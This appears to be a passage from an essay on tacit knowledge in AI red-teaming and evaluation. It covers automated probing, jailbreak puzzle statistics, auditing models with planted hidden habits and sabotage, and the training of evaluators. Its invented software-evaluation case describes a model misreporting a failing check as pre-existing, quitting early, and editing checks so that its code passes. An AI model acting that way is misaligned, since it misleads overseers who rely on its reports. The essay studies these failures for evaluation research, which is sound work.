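Participants also differed about what red-teaming is for. Twenty of the 22 saw it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and wanted a high share of successful attempts, wide coverage and variety. The other two saw it as a sorting task, in which people decide beforehand what counts as bad and then measure how accurately they detect it. The first group would welcome the discovery of a type of failure that nobody had thought of, but the sorting task would have no label for it.

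Even the searchers had trouble counting successes. A model may refuse a request and then partly answer it in the next paragraph. It may agree to a dangerous request but give harmless, invented instructions. A prompt may work once and then fail. Participants had no common way of deciding such cases. Many left the decision to another language model, partly because there was so much material. One competition produced more than two million interactions. Eight participants included some human checking, but most participants had no specific criteria for choosing the people who did it.

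In companies, managers may influence the decision. Ren and colleagues recruited their 17 participants through professional and social networks, then through referrals. The group included company staff, outside contractors, product managers and university researchers. Fifteen of the interviews lasted between 26 and 102 minutes, and the researchers used the first two to improve their questions.

Participants who worked for contractors described red-teaming as imitating hackers to find technical flaws. Some people inside technology companies described it as closer to evaluating how systems and users respond, and a risk-management expert compared it to moderating internet content. When the researchers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to the customers of an online shop.

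Some participants also described pressure over results. One said that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the testers should let the "blue team" defending the system win. Another, who had tested weather-forecasting software, said his managers first thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might make good publicity, but furiously ordered the team to stop after the tests exposed a serious design flaw. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her firm aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

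A newcomer to any of these teams would quickly learn, without written rules, what her colleagues accept. But she would be learning what is safe to report as well as what is true, and she might have trouble telling them apart. Being on the team can also limit where a tester thinks to look. One participant said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. An auditor may therefore want to learn a profession's standards without absorbing those of the company she is checking.

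These accounts come from a small number of people in one country, and Ren and colleagues couldn't check the stories about managers against other evidence. Still, the accounts show that saying practitioners accept a standard is incomplete without saying which practitioners accept it and whether they were free to object.

### Does a community know anything that its members don't?

The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks Collins has misdescribed what happens when people come to share a standard. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that people routinely confuse "collective" with "social". That people learn from and react to one another is a social fact, whereas a collective fact would require the group to have knowledge as a group. Turner says Collins's evidence shows only social facts.

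He traces the mistake to neo-Kantian philosophy, which he says confused logical claims about what must be so with factual claims about groups. Someone could make the same mistake about probing. Suppose two probers both ignore the Portuguese sentence in the soup recipe. An observer can write down an assumption that would justify them both, such as "stray foreign words don't matter". It doesn't follow that either of them holds it, because they may have different reasons for ignoring the sentence. One may have chased twenty such sentences and found nothing, while the other may have reported one in her first week and seen her colleagues smile.

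On this view, a community's standards could be just individual habits that people have adjusted to one another through feedback. When a tester reports something trivial and a colleague shrugs, the tester is slower to report the next one. After a year of this, ten people may judge most transcripts alike, with no knowledge existing beyond what is in those ten people and their exchanges.

If that is right, a trainee needs the community's feedback but may not need to belong to it. An institute could send her 200 short transcripts to judge. After each one, she would see what several experienced probers had decided and why. If her judgements came to match theirs on new transcripts, she would have learned the standard without meeting them. Many more people could train this way than could spend a year sitting beside an expert.

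Collins replies, in part, that he never needed a group mind. According to *Introduction* (2014), a book chapter on tacit knowledge, he says his account is for the "ontologically bashful", meaning people reluctant to add strange new things to their list of what exists. On the chapter's reading, his account doesn't carry the burdens of the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of a collective consciousness.

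The rest of Collins's argument is about new situations. The 200 transcripts are like the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and he thinks only someone who takes part in the community's life can continue it as the community does. Collins and Thorne add that the exposure must be structured, citing Collins as an example. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field well, but they say he still lacked something needed to judge papers as the physicists did, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

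But the same example could also support Turner's view. Physics students solve many problems and find out each time whether they were right. Collins didn't, and perhaps he lacked only that practice. The argument about new situations isn't decisive either, because members of the community have also seen a limited number of cases. If they can handle a new case after seeing those, a trainee who has seen similar ones might too.

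Collins's best answer is probably that members of a community keep correcting one another as new cases come up, while a packaged set of exercises doesn't change. But the institute could send the trainee new exercises every month, with corrections from working probers, and let her argue back. She would then be almost a member of the community, so the two sides may disagree less about training than about what to call it. Nobody seems to have tested how long packaged feedback stays useful for probers. An institute could train one group with exercises and another through placements, then compare both with working probers immediately and a year later. Collins's view suggests that the exercise group would fall behind as standards changed. If it kept up, the case for placements would be much weaker.

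### One community or several?

Both sides assume there is a standard for the trainee to match. For red-teaming, the studies suggest there are several. Gillespie and colleagues say that each company is rapidly developing its own version, with definitions that vary with its priorities and brand. Ren and colleagues found differences between employers, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found differences between academic backgrounds. Singh and colleagues report that people who had done red-teaming in other fields often object to calling testing by prompts alone "red-teaming", because it ignores those fields' lessons about examining the whole organisation around a system. Hobbyists who talk in private channels may have other standards. People who specialise in capability elicitation may be closer to agreement, since government testing bodies from several countries have published joint advice.

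It would be possible to measure this. Suppose two testers from the same team each label 100 answers, and each marks 20 as harmful. They agree on 90 of the 100. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because both call most answers harmless. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa:

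κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two testers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If testers from two different companies also marked 20 answers each but agreed on only 70 of the 100, kappa would be about 0.06, barely better than chance.

High values inside teams and low values between them would suggest several communities, each with a standard that a newcomer could learn. Low values everywhere would mean there was no settled standard to teach. High values everywhere would suggest one community, but could also mean that everyone had copied the same dataset. The measure can't show whose labels are right, and these figures are invented.

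### Writing the standard before people agree

If standards do differ, anyone writing a manual now has to choose one group's standard or use words vague enough for everyone to accept. A rule such as "Report significant harms" would let each company keep its current practice. An auditor in Illinois, whose work must follow "generally accepted" standards, would then have to find out which groups had accepted which standards.

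Choosing one group's standard also has risks. People adopt categories because they are available, as those who reused datasets did, so an early manual could spread before anyone had argued about it. Companies may treat the manual as the most they need to do. One of Ren and colleagues' participants worked in a four-person team that checked a social media company's automatic comments against assigned keywords, and he said the team's discussions never went beyond those words.

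People may not discover that they disagree until they see something definite in writing, so waiting for agreement isn't obviously better. If a draft requires a failure to appear in three runs out of five before it counts as real, a team that thinks one is enough can object. The draft could also include disputed transcripts, with the date and each side's verdict and reasons. A trainee would learn where competent people differ, and an examiner could mark her reasoning instead of her verdict. The song lyrics would be a good first case.

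## Does automated probing show that the skill can be made explicit?

A company could build a program to do the probing instead of writing a manual for it. Collins calls this mechanization and counts it among his four ways of making a task explicit. If a program found a model's weaknesses as reliably as an experienced red-teamer does, that part of red-teaming would be explicit in one of his senses, even if no red-teamer could explain how to do it.

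Automated probing would make the skill explicit in an odd sense. Most probing programs now use a language model to write their questions. A trained model is a file of billions of numbers, and its owner could send copies to a hundred auditors, which no expert can do with what she knows. But an auditor who opens the file can't see why the program tried one question instead of another, and the people who trained the model usually can't either. By contrast, anyone could read Goldberg's formulas for imitating clinicians and see how much weight each test score carried.

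Collins defends mechanization by arguing that people who build a machine can interpret it. This is plausible for a robot that steers by Polanyi's formula, but less convincing for a trained model, which people can build and use while understanding little of what happens inside. The auditor is then like a pupil with a calculator, who gets the right answer but still can't do long division. Thornton would point out that someone else building a machine doesn't change what the auditor herself knows.

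The difference matters when somebody disputes a result. Suppose the program gets no full answers from a homework helper in 10,000 attempts, and a parent asks whether the testing was thorough enough. The auditor can provide the transcripts. She can also ask the probing model to explain its choices, but a fluent explanation, like a human expert's, may not describe what produced them. Unless she has some of the skill herself, she may not be able to tell whether the attempts differed in substance or only in wording.

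### What people still supply

Most automated probing repeats a simple cycle of generating attempts, scoring the replies and revising. For the homework helper, one language model might write twenty questions in the voice of a nine-year-old. The helper replies, and a second model marks whether each reply contains a full answer. The first model then uses the marks to write twenty more questions, and the cycle continues until the program succeeds or runs out of budget. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for automating: skilled people are slow, expensive and hard to find in the numbers that frequent testing needs.

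Somebody had to tell this program to look for full answers, and probably gave it a few starting examples. Somebody also had to write the marking rule, which is difficult because a hint can contain every step except the last. The program will apply that rule thousands of times, even where it is wrong. Some researchers deliberately keep people involved. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), on testing image generators, describes an attempt to combine human influence over the prompts with the scale of automation.

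Even the wording of the instructions can change the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on programs. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and from no definition of harm to criteria for each category.

They then tested how much this variation matters. They had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacking model produced 100 attempts from each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all.

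The program succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. It also did better with short or long instructions than with medium ones. Success rates were higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues varied the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts. With so few originals, it is hard to be sure which feature made the difference.

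Two auditors could therefore run the same program on the same model and get different results because they briefed it differently. Some of the skill has moved from writing the attempts to writing the brief. People can write down part of that skill too, as the study shows. But Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery", since instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

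Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a similar point about claims that programs are making human testers unnecessary. A benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers have already chosen, so neither a person nor a program working inside it can find a harm the developers left out. Gaikwad found that prompts in other languages produced harms in a current model that English benchmarks missed. Similarly, a program that questions the homework helper only in English will never detect that the helper gives full answers in Welsh, so somebody has to think of testing it in Welsh.

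### Programs against people

The largest set of figures comes from Dreadnode, a company that runs a free website of puzzles in which users try to get past a language model's defences. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made at 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Each time a user took on a puzzle counted as one case, however many attempts it involved. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases where they used a program at some point and in 47.6% of cases where they worked only by hand.

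In 187 of the 347 cases classed as "automated", the user had also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated cases. Users may have written a program only after failing to solve a puzzle by hand, so the difference doesn't show that manual work reduced success.

Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who was using a program from signs such as the number and timing of requests. One of their starting rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries would usually count as a manual failure. Users who could write a program may also have been better at the puzzles anyway. But the researchers point out that people had more reason to automate hard puzzles, which would lower the automated success rate. These biases have opposing effects on the comparison, and the figures don't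 show how large each one is.

Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The researchers describe this as about 5.2 times faster, though their medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. Again, easy puzzles may explain much of the difference, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute. The most revealing difference may be in the number of attempts, which averaged 472.5 in automated sessions and 8 in manual ones.

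### When success rates can be compared

Anyone who makes 472 attempts has many more chances to get lucky. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts give an 8% chance of at least one success and 472 attempts give a 99% chance. A person and a program could therefore write equally good questions but have very different success rates because one makes more attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because both people and programs learn from failures, but trying more often still helps.

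Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published work. One study reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. But for each goal, the study judged the new method on the best of 392 replies and the established method on a single reply. They compare this with a drug trial that counts two-year survival for patients on the new drug and three-year survival for everyone else.

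They also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent each of 160 plain requests to an older model 50 times, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 elaborate methods, but the two teams used different judges, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. One, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the two rates be worth comparing. The Dreadnode figures don't meet this condition for judging whether people or programs write better attempts. They come closer for judging which approach is more likely to solve a puzzle eventually, however many attempts it takes.

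The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that each rate must measure what it claims to. One team wrote ten test requests meant to break AI companies' rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous on this test, though it might have done little wrong.

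Errors by the judge can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate for single attempts will be:

*h*α + *f*(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. For one model, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The same could happen in a contest between people and programs if a program's attempts produced stranger replies that were harder to judge.

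In a fair contest, the person and the program would have the same goals and an agreed limit on attempts or spending, and the markers wouldn't know who had made each attempt. An equal number of attempts would favour a thoughtful person, while equal spending would probably favour the program. Fairness matters to an auditor who wants to say that a program can replace an expert. It doesn't matter much to a company that only wants to find and fix a fault, because one real failure is useful whether it took eight attempts or eight thousand.

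### Finding faults that someone planted

Researchers can make scoring easier by planting a fault themselves, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigating program based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its habit. Another model checked whether any guess was right.

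Using only ordinary conversation, the program identified the habit in 35.5% of runs. With the best of the extra tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0%. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had reported that a different agent found seven out of ten planted behaviours. These rates don't show how the programs compare with a person, and allowing ten guesses is generous because it makes a correct one more likely.

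Planted faults make it possible to tell a program when it has missed something, which is feedback that probers usually lack. But the researchers chose these faults, so finding them doesn't show that the program would detect a fault nobody had imagined.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but didn't help the investigating program. It used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful evidence or failed to turn that evidence into the right guess, much as a trainee with a full list of warning signs can still miss the line that matters. A tool meant to push the target model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

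For now, some organisations use people and programs together. In a blind test in 2026, Anthropic asked a human auditor working with an automated agent to identify which of five models it had trained to sabotage its work. Three had been. If such a pair does well, its score won't show how much of the skill was in the program.

### Can a program learn what experts tell one another?

Collins and Thorne have a reason to expect programs based on language models to keep missing experts' newest judgements, even with better tools. Language models learn mostly from written text, while experts form these judgements in small, closed groups, mostly by talking. They count emails and text messages as talk once people know each other face to face. Models have no access to these conversations, partly because people don't include them. A probing program might therefore apply every published standard but still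 dismiss stray sentences in Portuguese a month after experienced testers stopped doing so.

Collins and Thorne draw some of their evidence about models from altered versions of the Monty Hall problem. In Fraser's version, the doors were glass, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT got this version wrong at first, and Collins and Thorne attribute its later success to people's writing or corrections, not to better reasoning.

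In late April 2025, they tried a version that nobody had discussed. The survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car in one box and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host shows her a goat in box C and lets her switch. The answers from all 20 language models on the panel were that she should switch, because that would improve her chance of getting the car. None of the answers took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol. If she wants a goat, she should keep box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one.

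Collins and Thorne then explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people, asked them about the apocalypse and got 14 replies. They rejected two replies that gave no reasons and two from people who had started disputing the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more than a car, and one concluded that it was "about context", although some still struggled with the probabilities.

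The contrast is striking, but the test was probably easier for the people. Someone who has just heard a puzzle's solution and then hears the puzzle again with an apocalypse added will suspect that the apocalypse matters. The models had no such warning, and in most puzzles the story doesn't affect the answer. The 20 models also weren't independent respondents, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Google's Gemini, and the test had only one question.

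Another of Collins's experiments fits the theory less well. After ChatGPT had learned to cope with glass doors, he made the doors solid again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone had published that version, so the model had apparently carried something over from puzzles that people had written about. Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how it did this.

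Still, a model can go badly wrong on familiar material. Collins and Thorne report that when Nikhil Anand put a dead cat into Schrödinger's thought experiment, GPT-4o gave it a 50% chance of being alive. A probing program could make the same kind of mistake if it recognised a well-known failure in a transcript but missed the detail that made it harmless.

### The case against Collins and Thorne

Probers work with text all day, so much of their expert exchange is already written. The red-teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed shared much of what they knew online. Some of their channels are private, but a laboratory could train a model on its own messages and notes. The obstacle would then be permission, which Collins would class as a reason relational knowledge stays tacit. He could answer that private messages depend on what their readers already share. A colleague who was there on Tuesday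 would understand "Same as Tuesday, ignore it", but a model trained on that message may not know what happened that day.

Developers also train models on human feedback, by having people rate or correct answers and adjusting the model to match. On Turner's view, people acquire shared standards in much the same way, so a model might acquire them too. Collins and Thorne regard this as people putting their own judgements in by hand, and say that the intelligence therefore remains in the people. An auditor needn't settle where the intelligence lies if the program judges a transcript correctly, but she should care whose feedback it was, because a model trained by hurried raters will learn their hurried judgements. Unless the feedback continues, the model's standards will also become outdated, as an expert's do when they lose touch with their field.

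Models have also improved quickly since April 2025. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several narrow research tasks on which AI agents have beaten human experts, such as improving a small language model's performance. Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two, so a correct answer today wouldn't refute them. But their theory is hard to test, because they can explain almost any success by supposing that somebody had already written about the problem. The clearest test would use new, unpublished puzzles, and the defecating goats example suggests that models would solve at least some of them.

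Collins and Thorne also concede that speech could change matters. Models can now handle spoken language, or soon will, and Collins and Thorne can imagine placing one among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation as Collins did. It would still lack the general apprenticeship that Collins missed, but they suggest that designers might one day give a model exposure structured in this way. They would worry about a model that learned from everybody's speech, because nobody would control who joined the discussion. They describe themselves as "analysts not prophets", and their case is about how people currently train models.

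### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested newer models on work that demands more judgement than a puzzle. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a certain type of model. The agents couldn't look up the answers because they weren't online.

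An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on using the model and further credit for computing. It reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the researchers' question about failures had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, which proved too pessimistic. But the original authors rejected both finished papers, scoring one 2 out of six and the other 1.

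The agents' early ideas were much like the authors', but the agents misjudged when they had tested an idea properly. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods and settled on one after about five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A prober makes the same mistake when she rewords a question six times and reports that the model can't answer it.

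Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a similar pattern in computer network testing, where most agents declared themselves finished early while people kept finding weaknesses throughout their allotted time.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the papers remained seriously flawed. The reviewers listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again with a better experiment.

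Collins could say that the agents had the written criticisms but lacked the community's sense of which ones were fatal. That fits what happened, but so do other explanations. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became attached to an idea too early. Human researchers have these failings too, and better software or training might correct them without the model having to socialize with experts.

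Two papers prove little. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced nearly all the same failures, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But much useful probing, unlike a conference paper, doesn't have to be original. The study gives auditors good reason not to assume that a program that can run every experiment will also stop at the right time. Testing whether this is true of probing would mean using Kirgis and colleagues' method with an experienced prober in place of the original authors, and a model that she had examined but not yet written about.

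## What can a manual, practice and supervised work each pass on?

Organisations that need evaluators now have to train people, even if programs later take over part of the work. A trainee can learn from a manual, from exercises or by working beside an experienced colleague. Writing a manual takes up an expert's time once, but supervised work takes up that time with every trainee, so organisations benefit from knowing which parts of the job require supervision.

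### Forty software tasks

In this invented case, an evaluator wants to know how many of 40 small software tasks a model can do without help. In one task, a library's program lists overdue books in the wrong order, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. The model solves a task if its program passes all of the task's automatic checks. On the first run, it solves 12.

She looks at the settings first. The software that runs the model stops any program after 30 seconds, but the checks for two of the tasks take nearly a minute. On two others, the model wrote a good program but saved it in the wrong folder, because nobody had specified which one to use. A fifth task needs software that the test computer lacks. She fixes these problems and runs the five tasks again. All five succeed, which brings the total to 17.

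Then she reads the transcripts of the 23 failures. In the ninth, the model completes most of the task, detects that one check still fails and confidently writes in its summary that the remaining error was there before it started. This reminds her of the fourth transcript, where the model had left a problem for "a future update". She goes back through the transcripts and finds that the model stopped early on six tasks, with most of its budget unused. She changes the set-up so that the software sends any failed check back to the model with an instruction to continue. The model now solves three of the six, which brings its total to 20.

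Two of the remaining tasks involve dates. The model reads 3/4 as March 4, but the program's users mean 3 April. When the evaluator adds a sentence saying that the users are in Britain, the model solves both. The score is 22 if that sentence counts as fair background information, or 20 if it gives away the mistake. The difference could matter if, for example, a company has promised extra safety checks for any model that solves more than half of the tasks.

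### Three questions, asked in order

A trainer can classify each step by asking these questions and stopping at the first yes:

1. Could a written sentence let a stranger do it?
2. If not, would practice with feedback be enough, without joining the community?
3. If not, does the right answer depend on what practitioners accept?

A yes to the first question suggests relational knowledge, a yes to the second suggests somatic knowledge, and a yes to the third suggests collective knowledge. The stranger is a competent programmer who has never tested a model or met the evaluator. Someone who had never programmed would need much more explanation than a sentence about folders.

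The order of the questions matters because almost everything the evaluator does, even reading English, depends on a community in some way. A trainer who asked the third question first could classify the whole job as collective, and might arrange a year's placement to teach a fact about time limits.

A manual can pass on the settings. A stranger could follow the instruction "Time the slowest check, then set the limit to at least twice that", and similar instructions would cover the folder and the missing software.

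A manual probably can't teach someone to notice that the model stops early. A stranger told to look for it could still miss it in the ninth transcript because the summary sounds reasonable. But he could improve by marking suspicious places in old transcripts and then checking what happened when somebody made the model continue. He wouldn't need to know any other evaluators to do this.

A manual can't teach an evaluator whether a hint is fair. The rule "Don't give hints" isn't enough, because every task description contains some information. Practice doesn't help much either, because the model solves the date tasks with the hint and fails without it, and neither result shows whether the hint was fair. The only useful feedback comes from other evaluators. If Turner is right, a trainee could learn from their verdicts without joining their group, but she would still be learning what they accept.

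| Step | Tasks solved | First yes | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 12 | – | – |
| Fix the time limit, the folder and the missing software | 17 | Question 1 | Relational |
| Notice that the model stops early, and change the set-up | 20 | Question 2 | Somatic, though open to dispute |
| Decide whether the sentence about Britain is fair | 20 or 22 | Question 3 | Collective |

A manual, practice and supervised work can't pass on knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, the evaluator doesn't know why the model gives up on some tasks and not others, and perhaps nobody does. If nobody does, the explanation isn't tacit knowledge of any kind.

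### A step two careful people would classify differently

Suppose two trainers, Ana and Ben, disagree about the early stopping. Ana thinks it is relational because the evaluator who found the problem can now write "If a check fails and there is budget left, send the result back and ask the model to continue." A stranger could follow this instruction without reading any transcripts. A programmer could build it into the software, so the next evaluator would never have to think about it.

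Ben objects that Ana's sentence records what the evaluator found, but not how to find such things. The next model might give up in another way, perhaps by solving an easier version of the task and describing it as the original, and the sentence wouldn't help an evaluator notice that.

They could test this by giving ten strangers the sentence, along with transcripts from the old model and from one that gives up differently. If the strangers caught nearly every case from the old model and hardly any from the new one, Ana and Ben would both be right, because Ana was classifying the task of removing a known fault and Ben the task of finding the next one. A trainer therefore has to say exactly what the task is before asking the three questions.

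### What checklists and logs can carry

Checklists and shared logs work well for passing on the relational part of the skill. A good checklist item names an action and a result the reader can see. With an item such as "Check the time limit", a newcomer has to guess what to check it against.

A log records what each evaluator changed, on which model and with what effect, including the changes that did nothing. It also helps people shorten the checklist. If the log shows that the folder problem occurred in only one version of the software, they can delete the line about it when they stop using that version. Much of this know-how goes out of date, so without such deletions the checklist will fill up with advice about models and tools that nobody uses.

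A checklist can't include what nobody has noticed, or list every situation in which an instruction doesn't apply. Suppose a new evaluator follows Ana's sentence with a different model. After the fourth request to continue, this model edits the checks so that its program passes them. The score rises by three, but those successes are fake, even though the evaluator followed every instruction correctly.

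METR tells testers who have several versions of a model or its scaffolding to use the one that performs best. This rule is sensible, but it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an evaluator tries ten versions on the 40 tasks, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each task. The versions would average 20 successes, but the best of the ten would typically score about 25 by luck. Running that version on the reserved test set would probably show that its high score was luck, provided she hadn't already used those tasks to choose it.

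Some people want to share whole test situations as well as settings. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, about how to do more red-teaming while protecting the expertise and well-being of the people who do it. The organisers' suggestions included scenario libraries, role prompts for red-teamers, and calibration methods to bring automated testing into line with human expertise.

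A scenario library for the homework helper might include a tired nine-year-old who asks the same question four times, and a parent who only wants to check an answer. A newcomer could use both scenarios on her first day. The people with the best scenarios may never have published anything. The HEARTS (2026) workshop let practitioners who hadn't written research papers apply by answering short questions, according to its web page. The workshop took place in Barcelona on April 14, but its abstract and web page describe its aims, not its results.

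*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a rubric for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use. The team checks whether the scenario is coherent, applicable and useful for a structured test, and considers which perspectives are missing and how to define success. These are good questions, but a team of engineers without children could honestly answer that no perspective was missing from a scenario about a nine-year-old.

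### How the wording of a manual can change the results

Even when a manual is accurate, its wording can affect what its readers find. The best evidence comes from the experiment in which Feffer and colleagues gave an attacking program 45 versions of its instructions. A language model scored the 20,812 usable results from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attempts that succeeded |
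|---|---|
| Names the harm broadly | 18.3% |
| Names the harm at a middle level of detail | 16.1% |
| Names the harm precisely | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model to attack. In the researchers' analysis, a typical change in the harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. But the four features in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in results, so even if an author got all four right, most of the outcome would depend on other things.

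The results don't support a simple rule for how precise instructions should be. For psychological harm, the success rate was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% with the intermediate ones and 22.7% with the most precise. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, it fell with each increase in precision.

Examples seem more promising, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks from the figures, because only two of the five original texts, Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's, contained any. Only Meta's and the UK institute's defined harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger a safety refusal. If so, definitions may not be a problem in a manual for people, who are unlikely to refuse a job because they have read a definition.

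All five originals came from exercises in which people did the testing, but only programs took part in the experiment. Feffer and colleagues say that such simulations can't replace research with human participants. People can ask what an instruction means, for example, and the researchers point out that in-person exercises may have included clarifying conversations that the published reports leave out. Some written instructions may therefore look sufficient only because an organiser was there to explain them.

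They also compared instructions for people with instructions for programs. Instructions for programs often tell the model that it is an expert but give little detail about what an expert would do. Organisers of human exercises can recruit experts instead. In an exercise by Gray Swan, an AI security company, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours' work. Their instructions included "Use your best judgement to determine what is worth your time and effort." That is reasonable advice for a professional, but it doesn't teach a beginner how to judge what is worth her time.

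Examples may also narrow the range of failures readers find, which success rates don't show. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier research that found a trade-off between giving people more information for a creative task and the variety of what they produced. If Ana's manual quotes "the remaining error was there before I started" as an example of giving up, readers will probably find that sentence more often, but they may pay less attention to a model that solves an easier task instead. Several very different examples might help, and a trainer could test this by giving each version of the page to different newcomers and counting the kinds of failure they find.

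Teams should also keep the exact instructions in their log. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without them. If publishing the instructions in full would help people misuse a model, a team can describe their main features, such as their length and whether they included examples.

### Practice when the trainer knows the answer

To gain somatic knowledge, a trainee needs many cases and, according to Kahneman and Klein, feedback on her mistakes. Ordinary evaluation provides the cases but no feedback on which of the model's abilities she missed.

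A trainer could supply that feedback by spoiling a set-up on purpose. He starts with a model that reliably solves 30 of the 40 tasks. Then he cuts off the last line of the instructions, removes a tool or makes the software end each run too early. The trainee sees a score of 14 and has to work out what is wrong. If she gets the score up to 24 and says she is finished, he can tell her that the model can solve six more tasks.

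Some exercises should have a sound set-up and a weak model, or the trainee will learn to expect a fault in every set-up. If she does ten exercises with faulty set-ups and ten with sound ones, and spends a week on each, she may find every fault but will also have spent ten weeks looking for faults that weren't there. The trainer should therefore mark her on when she stops looking as well as on what she finds.

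She could also write down how confident she is before seeing each answer. If she marks 20 failures as real limits of the model, each with 80% confidence, about 16 should turn out to be real. If only 10 do, she is overconfident, and she has learned this from exercises rather than from a report that other people relied on. Sheshadri and colleagues' models with planted habits could provide harder exercises.

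Han and E make a similar argument in *Scaling Human-Centered AI Red Teaming*, their statement of interest for the CHI workshop. They say that current workflows give testers little support for learning and for calibrating their judgement over time. They want organisations to use red-teaming to train people as well as to find failures, with time for feedback and reflection, and work that gets harder as people improve. Han has studied how novice tutors learn by doing. Their argument is based on learning research and professional experience, and the statement doesn't include a test with red-teamers.

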